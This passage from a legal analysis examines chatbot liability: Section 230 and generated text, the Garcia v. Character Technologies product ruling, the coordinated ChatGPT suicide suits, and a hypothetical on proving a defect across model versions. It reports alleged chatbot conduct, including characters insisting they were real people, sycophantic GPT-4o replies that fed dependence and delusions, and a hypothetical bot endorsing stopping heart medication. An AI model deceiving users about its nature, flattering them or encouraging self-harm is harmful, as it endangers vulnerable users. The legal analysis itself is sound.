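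For the pure invention, the vendor could only point to the training data and argue that the model "remixed" what other people had written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information never existed anywhere before the chatbot published it. It also cites Volokh's point that people, too, assemble libels out of words they have read. Marsh could hardly prove that no such text existed, since she can't search the vendor's training data. The better rule is the one the Texas court applied in *Chabot*, that the party claiming immunity must establish it, so the vendor would have to produce the text that accused her.

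All four examples assume that the user asked a neutral question. If the user instead types "Write a news report about Ellen Marsh stealing from her clients", the accusation comes from the user, although the model invents the details. Goldman has suggested that the law could end up treating the model and the user as co-creators. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, thinks that vendors are at least partial creators of what their chatbots write, because they control them so closely. But she told Brown that liability is hard to justify when a company has built reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. The suits over Grok's sexualised images raise this problem directly. Miller (2026) writes in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that one of them, brought by three teenagers from Tennessee, could test the limits of Section 230.

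### The nearest rulings

No US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer. Crowell & Moring still called the treatment of such products "an issue of first impression" in August 2026. The closest decisions are rulings on motions to dismiss in cases about advertising tools.

In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a case about scam advertisements on Facebook, a federal judge in California accepted that Meta could lose its Section 230 immunity by optimising an advertisement's appearance to attract more attention. The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) had bought a Chinese penny stock after seeing advertisements for investment groups. One advertisement appeared to show the television investor Kevin O'Leary promoting stock tips, according to Tushnet's blog post *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that the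 scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images from an advertiser's message. On March 24, Judge Richard Seeborg went further than the *Forrest* ruling and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that although the scammers had inspired the wording, "that language is still the creation of Meta."

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over a similar scam, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. He considered those tools "content neutral on their own". The two rulings fit the older law. Under that law, as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter (2026) describe it in *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies*, a tool that suggests keywords but leaves the choice to the advertiser is neutral. A chatbot composes the whole answer, so it is much closer to the tool in *Bouck*.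 *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that *Bouck* could be read as removing most newly generated text from the statute's protection.

*Bouck* is a fragile precedent, however. It does not bind other courts, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out, and the plaintiffs lost in June. Seeborg accepted Meta's argument that if it had helped write the advertisements, the suit was really about false statements that led people to buy securities, and federal law bars state-law class actions over such statements. In March, he had responded to Meta's point that software, not a person, reviewed the advertisements by remarking that Meta could not claim ignorance because it had chosen to use software. Goldman's blog criticizes him for not seriously examining when a machine "knows" something. The remark matters to AI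 vendors, but it concerned aiding and abetting fraud, so it would not establish actual malice in a defamation case.

Two other decisions concern AI that sorts content rather than writing it. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), another California federal judge held at the dismissal stage that X kept its immunity when it used AI to moderate posts. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit read the statute more narrowly. It revived a suit over a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to a child, treating the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. The Second Circuit had held in 2019 that Section 230 protected Facebook's recommendations, so the appeals courts disagree. A chatbot vendor would have trouble under the Third Circuit's approach, because writing an answer is surely at least as much a company's own speech as choosing which video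 to show.

The Munich court that ruled against Google faced the same factual question, although courts abroad do not apply Section 230. According to Techdirt's *Liability stories*, the court treated the AI Overview as Google's own content rather than as a list of search results.

### Which vendors have raised the defence

OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 when Mark Walters sued it for defamation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* interprets this as a tactical choice, since OpenAI could win on ordinary defamation law without risking an adverse ruling on immunity. Character.AI did not raise the defence when it was sued over the death of a 14-year-old user, according to Pete Furlong, who worked on the case against the company. He told Nolan that the omission was "kind of a recognition" that the defence would probably fail.

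*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reported that OpenAI invoked Section 230 in November 2025, in its answer to claims by the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. A company can include a defence in its answer without relying on it heavily, so this shows only that OpenAI has not given up the argument. It is more telling that OpenAI and Google left it out of their attempts to dismiss defamation suits, where premise 2 is easiest to satisfy. They may doubt premise 3. They may also want to claim free speech protection for the outputs, which would be awkward if they had just attributed them to somebody else.

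The defence has also become less valuable in California. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company can't appeal immediately when a judge denies it immunity under Section 230. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that platforms will have to fight long and costly cases before they can appeal. The delay could help someone suing an AI vendor, because she may reach discovery and get the vendor's records of the version that harmed her before any appeals court considers the immunity.

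### Proposals to exclude AI

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023 to settle the question by excluding generative AI from Section 230. Nolan reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill. A critic quoted in Digital Scholarship objected that the bill covered any claim involving "the use or provision" of generative AI and would therefore "eat the entire law". For instance, a website could lose its protection for a user's libellous post because the user had polished the post with a chatbot, even one unconnected to the website.

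A more narrowly drafted bill could meet that objection by removing Section 230 protection only from the company whose model generated the text, not from websites that host it. Hawley has since argued for repealing Section 230 altogether. If courts already consider most chatbot answers unprotected, repeal would affect social networks far more than chatbots.

### Whether updating makes the vendor a co-developer

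A company does not lose Section 230 immunity merely by updating someone else's content. In a trademark dispute between floral businesses, the plaintiffs alleged that the e-commerce platform Teleflora "actively and routinely publishes, codes, and updates substantial content" in its partners' online shops. A California federal court still applied Section 230 in January 2026 because Teleflora had not created the infringing material. The chatbot's case differs because florists supplied the shops' contents, while no third party wrote that Marsh went to prison. The vendor can count as the creator of that sentence without a history of updates, since a chatbot it had never updated would also have composed it.

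Updates matter more for faithful summaries and for text that a user has requested, where the vendor has to present its model as a neutral tool. Crowell & Moring advises companies to avoid prompts, rewrites and defaults that steer outputs according to their content. By that standard, xAI took a risk when it told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, but a vendor that only makes its chatbot faster does not. The update must also relate to the falsehood. Suppose a vendor trains its model to sound more confident, and the new version drops "allegedly" from news summaries. Each accusation still comes from a newspaper, but the vendor has removed the word that made it accurate. This is very close to deleting "not" in the *Roommates.com* example.

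A filter against false accusations is different, because if adding one made the vendor a co-developer of everything the filter missed, vendors would have a reason not to add one. That would repeat the mistake Congress tried to correct after the Prodigy case. *Ryan* supports treating filters as moderation, and subsection (c)(2) separately protects good-faith efforts to remove objectionable material. Adding a filter does not worsen the vendor's position, but it also does not turn false claims that the vendor's own chatbot generates into someone else's content.

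Some updates could even strengthen the claim to immunity. A version that searches the web is more likely than an offline one to quote or summarise a page that someone else wrote. A court may therefore treat two versions of the same product differently under Section 230, and it would have to examine the particular answer and the pages the chatbot fetched that day, which may since have changed. Crowell & Moring advises companies to label AI outputs and document their safeguards, so that they can show an output derives from what users wrote. A vendor without such records would struggle to prove premise 3, even if the harmful content did come from a blog.

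## Whether a chatbot is a product: Garcia v. Character Technologies

A plaintiff who sues over a chatbot's design rather than its words can more easily answer a Section 230 defense. But to claim strict liability, she must also persuade a court that the chatbot is a product. In May 2025, Megan Garcia persuaded a court in Florida at a preliminary stage of her suit against the maker of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. The case settled before trial, and vendors still argue in court that their chatbots are not products.

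### The app and the suit

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She alleged that two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to release a language model called LaMDA to the public in 2021, but that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The engineers left that November, founded Character Technologies and launched Character.AI about a year later. Until August 2024, the app had an age rating of 12 and over.

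Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. She alleges that he became addicted to it and withdrew from his ordinary life. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. Google had supplied the company with computing power and later paid for a licence to its model in a $2.7 billion deal.

### What the court decided

The defendants argued for dismissal mainly on two grounds, that the app was a service and that the First Amendment barred every claim. Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument at that stage.

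Florida follows section 402A of the American Law Institute's 1965 Restatement, which gives examples of products, such as a car and a chair, but no definition. Courts had generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and they had disagreed about whether social media platforms qualified. Conway discussed *Brookes v. Lyft*, a 2022 Florida trial court case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product for that claim because the alleged defect lay in the app itself and not in any idea it conveyed.

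Conway divided Garcia's complaint in the same way. She held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." Garcia complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, which are content. But Garcia also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content.

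Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without showing a relevant similarity. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the output was speech, so the company could raise the argument again with more evidence.

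She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She allowed the claims for product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment to proceed.

The ruling on Google also bears on the claim that a vendor's knowledge about one version doesn't carry over to the next. Garcia alleged that Google's internal reports had identified dangers in LaMDA and that Character.AI was built on that model. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Knowledge about one model could therefore count in a case about a later product that another company released under a different name. Garcia would still have had to prove the connection between the model and the product.

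### How the case ended

The defendants asked to appeal immediately, and Conway refused in July 2025 (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not available that day (Reuters, *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide*, 2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

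The case settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges can cite her ruling but do not have to follow it. Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope". Defense lawyers expect plaintiffs to have trouble later proving injury, causation and a feasible alternative design, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026).

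Character.AI has since gone bankrupt (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), so even a plaintiff with a strong product claim may now recover little from it. State attorneys general have asked the bankruptcy judge to deal with privacy and the protection of minors before the company sells its data (Law360, *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*). Users' chats could be evidence of what an old version of the chatbot wrote, so deleting them to protect privacy could make it harder for an injured user to sue.

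### Three features and the line between design and expression

The missing age check is the easiest of Garcia's complaints to classify as a design issue. She could describe it without quoting any chat, and an age check would not have changed what a character wrote to an adult. Causation would have been harder to prove, because Setzer was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. Confirming his age would have helped only if the company had then kept minors out or given them a more restricted version.

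A human-like persona is partly design and partly expression. According to the complaint, the characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm", displayed an ellipsis as if typing and often insisted that they were real people. The ellipsis is part of the interface and conveys no idea. The stutter is wording, but Garcia alleged that the company built such mannerisms into its characters generally, and Conway listed them with the design choices. A defendant could reply that novelists also give their characters mannerisms, and that a jury should not judge a writing style.

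A chatbot is least like a novel when it insists that it is real, because a novel's readers know that the characters are invented. Conway let the deceptive practices claim proceed partly because Garcia had alleged that her son believed the characters were real. Such insistence also weakens the claim about expectation, since a notice that a character is fictional does little good if the character then denies it.

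The wording of one harmful reply is expression, and under Conway's ruling it would not support a product claim by itself. If the user whom a chatbot tells to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine complains only that the reply was false, he is suing over information. He would do better to argue that the vendor should have made the chatbot check every dose against a medical reference before answering.

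Courts probably cannot maintain this distinction. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but that is true of almost anything a chatbot writes. A language model composes its replies in ways shaped by the vendor's training, whereas a Lyft driver's app does not compose the message that distracts him in that way. A good lawyer could therefore recast most complaints about a chatbot's wording as complaints about its training.

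One way to keep the distinction useful is to look at the change the plaintiff wants. An age check or a dose check applies whatever opinion the chatbot expresses, while a demand that it never criticise a certain medicine targets an idea. Some cases would still be difficult, because a filter for dangerous advice depends on what the advice says.

The distinction also affects how hard a claim is to prove after an update. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025 Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not replicate the behaviour after the company had added safety measures, but that test reveals little about the 2025 version. A claim about wording depends on someone having saved the chat, while a claim that a safeguard was missing is less vulnerable because the company's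 records should show when it added one.

### The arguments over the product label

People who want courts to treat chatbots as products argue mainly from the purpose of strict liability. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks that few approaches to AI harm "hold as much promise as products liability" (Sharkey, 2024, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). She later told The New York Times (in an article Currier quotes on a copyright blog) that definitions of a product should depend on who has "superior information to prevent these injuries". A chatbot vendor is an obvious candidate by that standard because it can test the model, compare complaints and change the product for everyone, while a user sees only her own conversations.

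Florida's courts have extended strict liability for similar reasons before. According to Conway's order, the Florida Supreme Court applied it to companies that lease out products because the reasons for imposing it on sellers also applied to them.

Defendants reply that a chatbot is intangible, but even the 1998 Restatement counts electricity as a product when its distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods. Their stronger argument is that a chatbot provides a service. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in California filings, according to National Law Review, and it told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

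A doctor who gives a patient the wrong dose is normally liable only for negligence, so a vendor could ask why software that gives the same advice should face a stricter rule. The usual answer is that a doctor advises one patient at a time and can explain her reasoning in court, whereas a vendor offers one version to millions of people and can spread the cost of injuries among them. But scale alone does not make something a product. A recommended ruling in *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), which the trial judge never adopted, stressed that Grindr had put its app on the market and profited from it. Reed Smith's *AI Enters the Exam Room* objects that the same is true of books and newspapers.

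Whether a chatbot is labeled a product may matter less than either side suggests. In March 2026, a California jury found for the plaintiff on negligence in *K.G.M.*, a suit over the design of social media platforms. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the product claims never reached the jury because the court had decided that the platforms were not products. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* still describes the verdict as a jury applying "product liability logic" to an algorithm. Meta and Google plan to appeal.

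Garcia's negligence claim did not depend on whether the chatbot was labeled a product either. Conway allowed it because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. A vendor that persuades a court to call its chatbot a service therefore avoids strict liability but can still be sued for negligence. Avoiding strict liability helps a careful vendor most when something goes wrong despite its precautions, such as when an update accidentally changes a setting.

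### The free speech defence

A chatbot could be a product and still produce protected speech. According to AEI, Character.AI argued that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that Garcia's suit would violate its users' right to receive the characters' messages.

FIRE, a free speech group, supported an early appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that without First Amendment protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems may provide, and that private plaintiffs could sue to make vendors remove views the plaintiffs dislike. This is a serious objection to claims about wording, but a much weaker one to an age check, which removes no view. An age check that shuts people out would still raise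 its own free speech questions.

Garcia answered that the company wanted to extend a right meant for "expressions of human volition" to a system whose outputs humans cannot control, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. This argument is compatible with her product claim, which assumed that the company could have made the app safer. A company can decide whether to admit children even if it cannot predict each sentence the model will write.

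Vendors have a similar difficulty, because a vendor that dismisses a harmful output as a bug cannot easily defend the same output as its own expression. Character.AI may have relied on its users' right to receive speech partly because that argument avoids this problem. Even if vendors win this argument, the First Amendment would not protect everything a chatbot writes, just as newspapers have free speech rights and still lose defamation suits.

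### Whether constant updating makes a chatbot a service

*Garcia* did not decide this question, which underlies an argument Google made in May 2026 in a father's suit over his son's suicide. Google argued that chatbots' "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). Outputs can be dynamic because the model responds differently to each user, or because the vendor keeps changing the model.

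Neither kind of change seems a good reason to exclude a chatbot from product liability. A medicine also affects each patient differently, and courts can still ask whether it is defective. Updating makes a chatbot resemble a service in that the user owns nothing she could keep unchanged and depends on the vendor's continuing work. But Florida holds companies that lease out machines strictly liable, even though they keep ownership and may repair the machines between customers. Electricity also counts as a product, even though its supplier constantly maintains the network.

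The strongest reason to disregard updates when deciding whether a chatbot is a product is that updating increases the vendor's control, which Sharkey's argument depends on. Also, if frequent updates turned a product into a service, a vendor could reduce its liability by updating more often. Vendors can fairly respond that strict liability for every version might discourage safety updates, since an update that removes one danger may introduce another. But a vendor also risks liability for the old version if it leaves a known danger in place.

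Calling the chatbot a service would also weaken the vendor's argument about timing. A service has no moment of sale, so in a negligence case the court can consider everything the vendor did or failed to do until the harm occurred. The vendor's argument is strongest for a product it sold once, long ago, and a constantly updated chatbot is hard to describe that way.

### Attempts to settle the question by rule

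The EU passed legislation in 2024 that made software a product. The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937, 2025), introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would do the same for AI systems. It would let injured people sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, or, under strict liability, a defective and unreasonably dangerous product.

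Several of its provisions would help people who sue over a product that has since changed:

- The definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a vendor could not put a harmful habit outside the design because nobody had intended it.
- A court could infer a defect in a design case without proof of a specific one, if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes alone did not explain it. This would help a plaintiff who cannot test the old version.
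- Vendors could not use their terms and conditions to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability.
- Harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so Ellen Marsh, the bookkeeper whom a chatbot falsely calls an embezzler, might have a product claim as well as a defamation claim.

The bill keeps the old rule on timing. The plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design existed "at the time of sale or distribution", unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. In a case about warnings, she must prove what the developer knew or should have foreseen when the product "left the developer's control". A chatbot that runs on the vendor's own computers never really leaves that control, and the bill does not explain how to apply either phrase to a product that changes every few weeks.

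It would at least make it hard for a developer to avoid strict liability by calling its own update a "substantial modification". The exemption for harm caused solely by such a modification covers only changes that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.

The bill has not advanced since the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025, according to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

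Such a bill might affect California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law does not classify AI as a product, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. A vendor sued by the user who took the wrong dose therefore cannot blame the chatbot, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the chatbot's reply, which may often amount to nearly the same argument. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and the state's labour federation supported it (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*).

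The American Law Institute is drafting *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to draw principles for AI harm from existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. The Institute's Council approved the project in October 2024, with Mark Geistfeld of New York University as its leader. The Institute scheduled a meeting of its advisers on a draft for June 26, 2026. The finished principles will not bind any court, but judges take guidance from the Institute, as the New Hampshire judge did in the golf car case.

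## Proving a defect in a version that has been replaced: the ChatGPT cases in California

*Garcia* settled before any jury could decide whether a chatbot was defective. Dozens of people are now asking California courts the same question about ChatGPT. Many of them blame GPT-4o and have to prove it was defective even though OpenAI removed it from the app in February 2026. OpenAI has also added safeguards since the first deaths, and whether a jury may hear about those safeguards depends on the court and the type of claim.

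### The coordinated cases

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits from four counties as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". In a coordinated proceeding, one judge supervises the exchange of evidence and rules on shared legal questions, but each suit remains separate. According to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs in seven of the suits requested coordination, and OpenAI supported them. Adam Raine's parents, whose suit is the oldest, opposed the request, as did First County Bank, the executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman.

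Murphy paused all twelve suits until a coordination judge took over, and in the meantime nobody could file a motion to force the other side to produce evidence. This delayed the Raines, who had sued in August 2025, but the wait was probably worthwhile for most of the others. In their petition, they predict "terabytes" of electronic data and many expert witnesses, which few families could handle alone.

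The group has since grown. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and lawyers filed four more private suits that they expect to join the group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). By December 1, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

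Schulman does not appear to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product or to have set a trial date. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, and each side can cite earlier rulings on social media. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two rulings from 2023. A California state judge dismissed a design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge examined each disputed feature separately. In Raine's case, the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation by February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter.

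A related case is going ahead in federal court. On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions, and his estate sued OpenAI in federal court. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the federal suit because the state suit covered the same events. Judge Richard Seeborg, who also decided *Bouck v. Meta*, refused on April 13. He accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He also rejected its argument that the families were seeking a favourable court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

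Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, accurately lists this ruling as a denied motion to dismiss, but Seeborg decided only that two courts could proceed at once. He did not decide whether GPT-4o was a product or had a defect. He reasoned that a chatbot might encourage violence against another person without encouraging suicide, or the reverse, and that OpenAI might have known about one risk but not the other. So even when two cases involve the same version, one plaintiff cannot automatically rely on another's evidence.

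### What the Raines allege, and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by his family's lawyers at Edelson PC, has seven causes of action. Two are for strict liability, one over ChatGPT's design and one over its lack of warnings, and two are for negligence on the same grounds. The others are for unfair competition, wrongful death, and the claims Adam could have brought had he lived. His parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards.

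They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent. They say the model remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy, flattered users, pressed them to keep talking and was available at any hour. They write that Adam's death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case", attributing the harmful output to the product's design rather than to a bug.

They also allege that OpenAI loosened its rules twice. Before May 8, 2024, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm. On that date, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly instructed ChatGPT to give users who brought it up space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", though it still was not to encourage self-harm. On February 12, 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead instructed the model to take extra care with the subject. Adam's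 chats then rose from a few dozen a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, according to the complaint.

The second change is weaker evidence than the complaint suggests. The rules come from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models ought to behave. A new edition on February 12 does not show that the chatbot Adam used on February 13 behaved differently, because OpenAI would still have had to train the model or rewrite its system prompt. A boy whose condition was getting worse might also have written more messages even under the old rules. His parents will need OpenAI's internal records to show that the new edition changed the chatbot's behavior. The first change came before Adam's first chat, so for him it was part of the original design. His parents can point to the rule it allegedly replaced as an alternative design.

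In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It blamed misuse, citing terms of use that require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Under the same terms, users rely on outputs at their own risk. OpenAI also argued that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

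The misuse argument has a serious weakness because California's jury instructions treat misuse as a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had written rules for conversations about self-harm, so it had foreseen such conversations. The argument from the terms of use is not much stronger, because the California Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964) that a maker cannot disclaim strict liability for injuries by contract.

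Causation is OpenAI's best argument, and it depends on the complete chat log. A hundred referrals to help carry more weight among a few hundred messages than among many thousands. They also suggest that the software detected the danger a hundred times, which supports the parents' complaint that it never ended the conversation. Because this argument relies on records of the version Adam used, OpenAI can hardly also claim that nobody can know how that version behaved now that it is gone.

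### One name, several versions

The petition for coordination describes the eight original suits as involving the same product "(and even version)". That description reasonably supports coordination, but it is too imprecise for proving a defect. OpenAI says that by early May 2025 it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it a year earlier.

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 came out two weeks after Adam Raine died. OpenAI then restored the earlier version, which he had probably been using, so his parents cannot offer it as the safer alternative. They can still use OpenAI's admission that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Soelberg chatted with GPT-4o for months before August 2025, so some of his conversations may have been with the flattering version, but identifying them would require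 dated logs.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, ten days after the coordination order. A model removed from the app can still exist. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o once before, when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and restored it for paying users within days after they protested. The researchers who collected OpenAI's fingerprints in 2026 found that it also kept dated versions of GPT-4o available to developers. But those versions date from 2024, and the app of early 2025 had later updates, its own system prompt and a memory of each user. An expert who tested one of them would be testing a product related to the one Adam used, but not the same.

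The newest suits mainly or entirely concern models other than GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026 after conversations that his father says turned towards suicide in late March. By then GPT-4o was no longer in the app. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, which he could count because the family had the chats.

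Differences between versions can also help a plaintiff. In *Shamblin*, one of the coordinated suits, the parents of a 23-year-old man blame ChatGPT as it was after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). In another suit, over a teenager's fatal overdose, the family alleges that earlier versions sometimes refused his questions about drugs and that GPT-4o gave more direct guidance, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*. If the family can prove this, it can point to the earlier versions as a safer design that OpenAI had already built and sold. But a model that only sometimes refuses may do so by chance, so the family would have to show that GPT-4o refused less often.

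### Eight weeks and three updates

Suppose Tom Ferris, a retired teacher, suspects that his pharmacist is tampering with his heart pills. He discusses this with a chatbot for eight weeks, stops taking the pills and has a stroke on day 56. During those weeks the vendor releases three updates, so Ferris has talked to four versions.

| Version | Days | What happened | What Ferris must prove | Record he needs most |
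|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–14 | The chatbot doubts his suspicion and suggests a second pharmacist | Nothing; he uses A for comparison | Chat log |
| B (retrained weights) | 15–35 | It begins to agree with him | Retraining made it too agreeable, and this fed his suspicion | Tests comparing A with B |
| C (new system prompt) | 36–49 | On day 44 it tells him that stopping the pills makes sense, and he stops | The design produced that answer, and the answer persuaded him | The system prompt, and the weights for rerunning the chat |
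| D (new filter for medical advice) | 50–56 | The filter misses his messages | A working filter would have got him back on the pills in time | The filter's logs |

Ferris has only the chat log, if he saved it, and the public release notes, which may describe update B as "a friendlier personality". The vendor has everything else, including the server records that show which version answered each message. The records matter because vendors often try a new version on a small share of users first, so Ferris might have had version C a week before its public release. In discovery he can ask for design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

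If the vendor kept versions B and C, an expert can measure what the second update did. She loads the saved conversation up to Ferris's message on day 44, has each version answer it 200 times, and counts how often it endorses stopping the pills. Say B does so 6 times (3 percent) and C does so 60 times (30 percent). The chance that Ferris would not have received that answer without the update is roughly

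$$\frac{p_C - p_B}{p_C} = \frac{0.30 - 0.03}{0.30} = 0.9$$

In a civil case, Ferris needs a figure above 0.5, so the update must have more than doubled the rate. Courts already reason this way about drugs. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law wanted evidence that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If version C had endorsed stopping the pills only 10 times in 200, the figure would be 0.4, and the difference between 6 and 10 could easily be due to chance.

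This test shows that the update probably caused the answer, but not that the answer caused Ferris to stop. It also requires the chatbot's stored memories of him, its settings and its filters, because without them the expert would be testing a different product. But she does not need to explain why the model produced those words. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model makes its choices. Counting answers avoids that problem, just as a drug trial can show harm before anyone understands how the drug causes it.

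The vendor might argue that four versions share the blame and that none contributed enough to the harm to be responsible. That argument is stronger when four companies each made one product. Here one vendor made all four versions, and under California law a defect need only be a substantial factor in the harm, not the sole cause. If B, C and D were all defective, Ferris does not need to divide the blame among them. The division matters only if one version was defective and the others were not.

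He can avoid most of this work by choosing a defect that all four versions had. If none of them did anything when a user reported stopping a prescribed medicine, he does not have to prove which update changed what. The Raines make a similar argument about Adam's conversations. They allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous exchanges and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

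### When the records are missing

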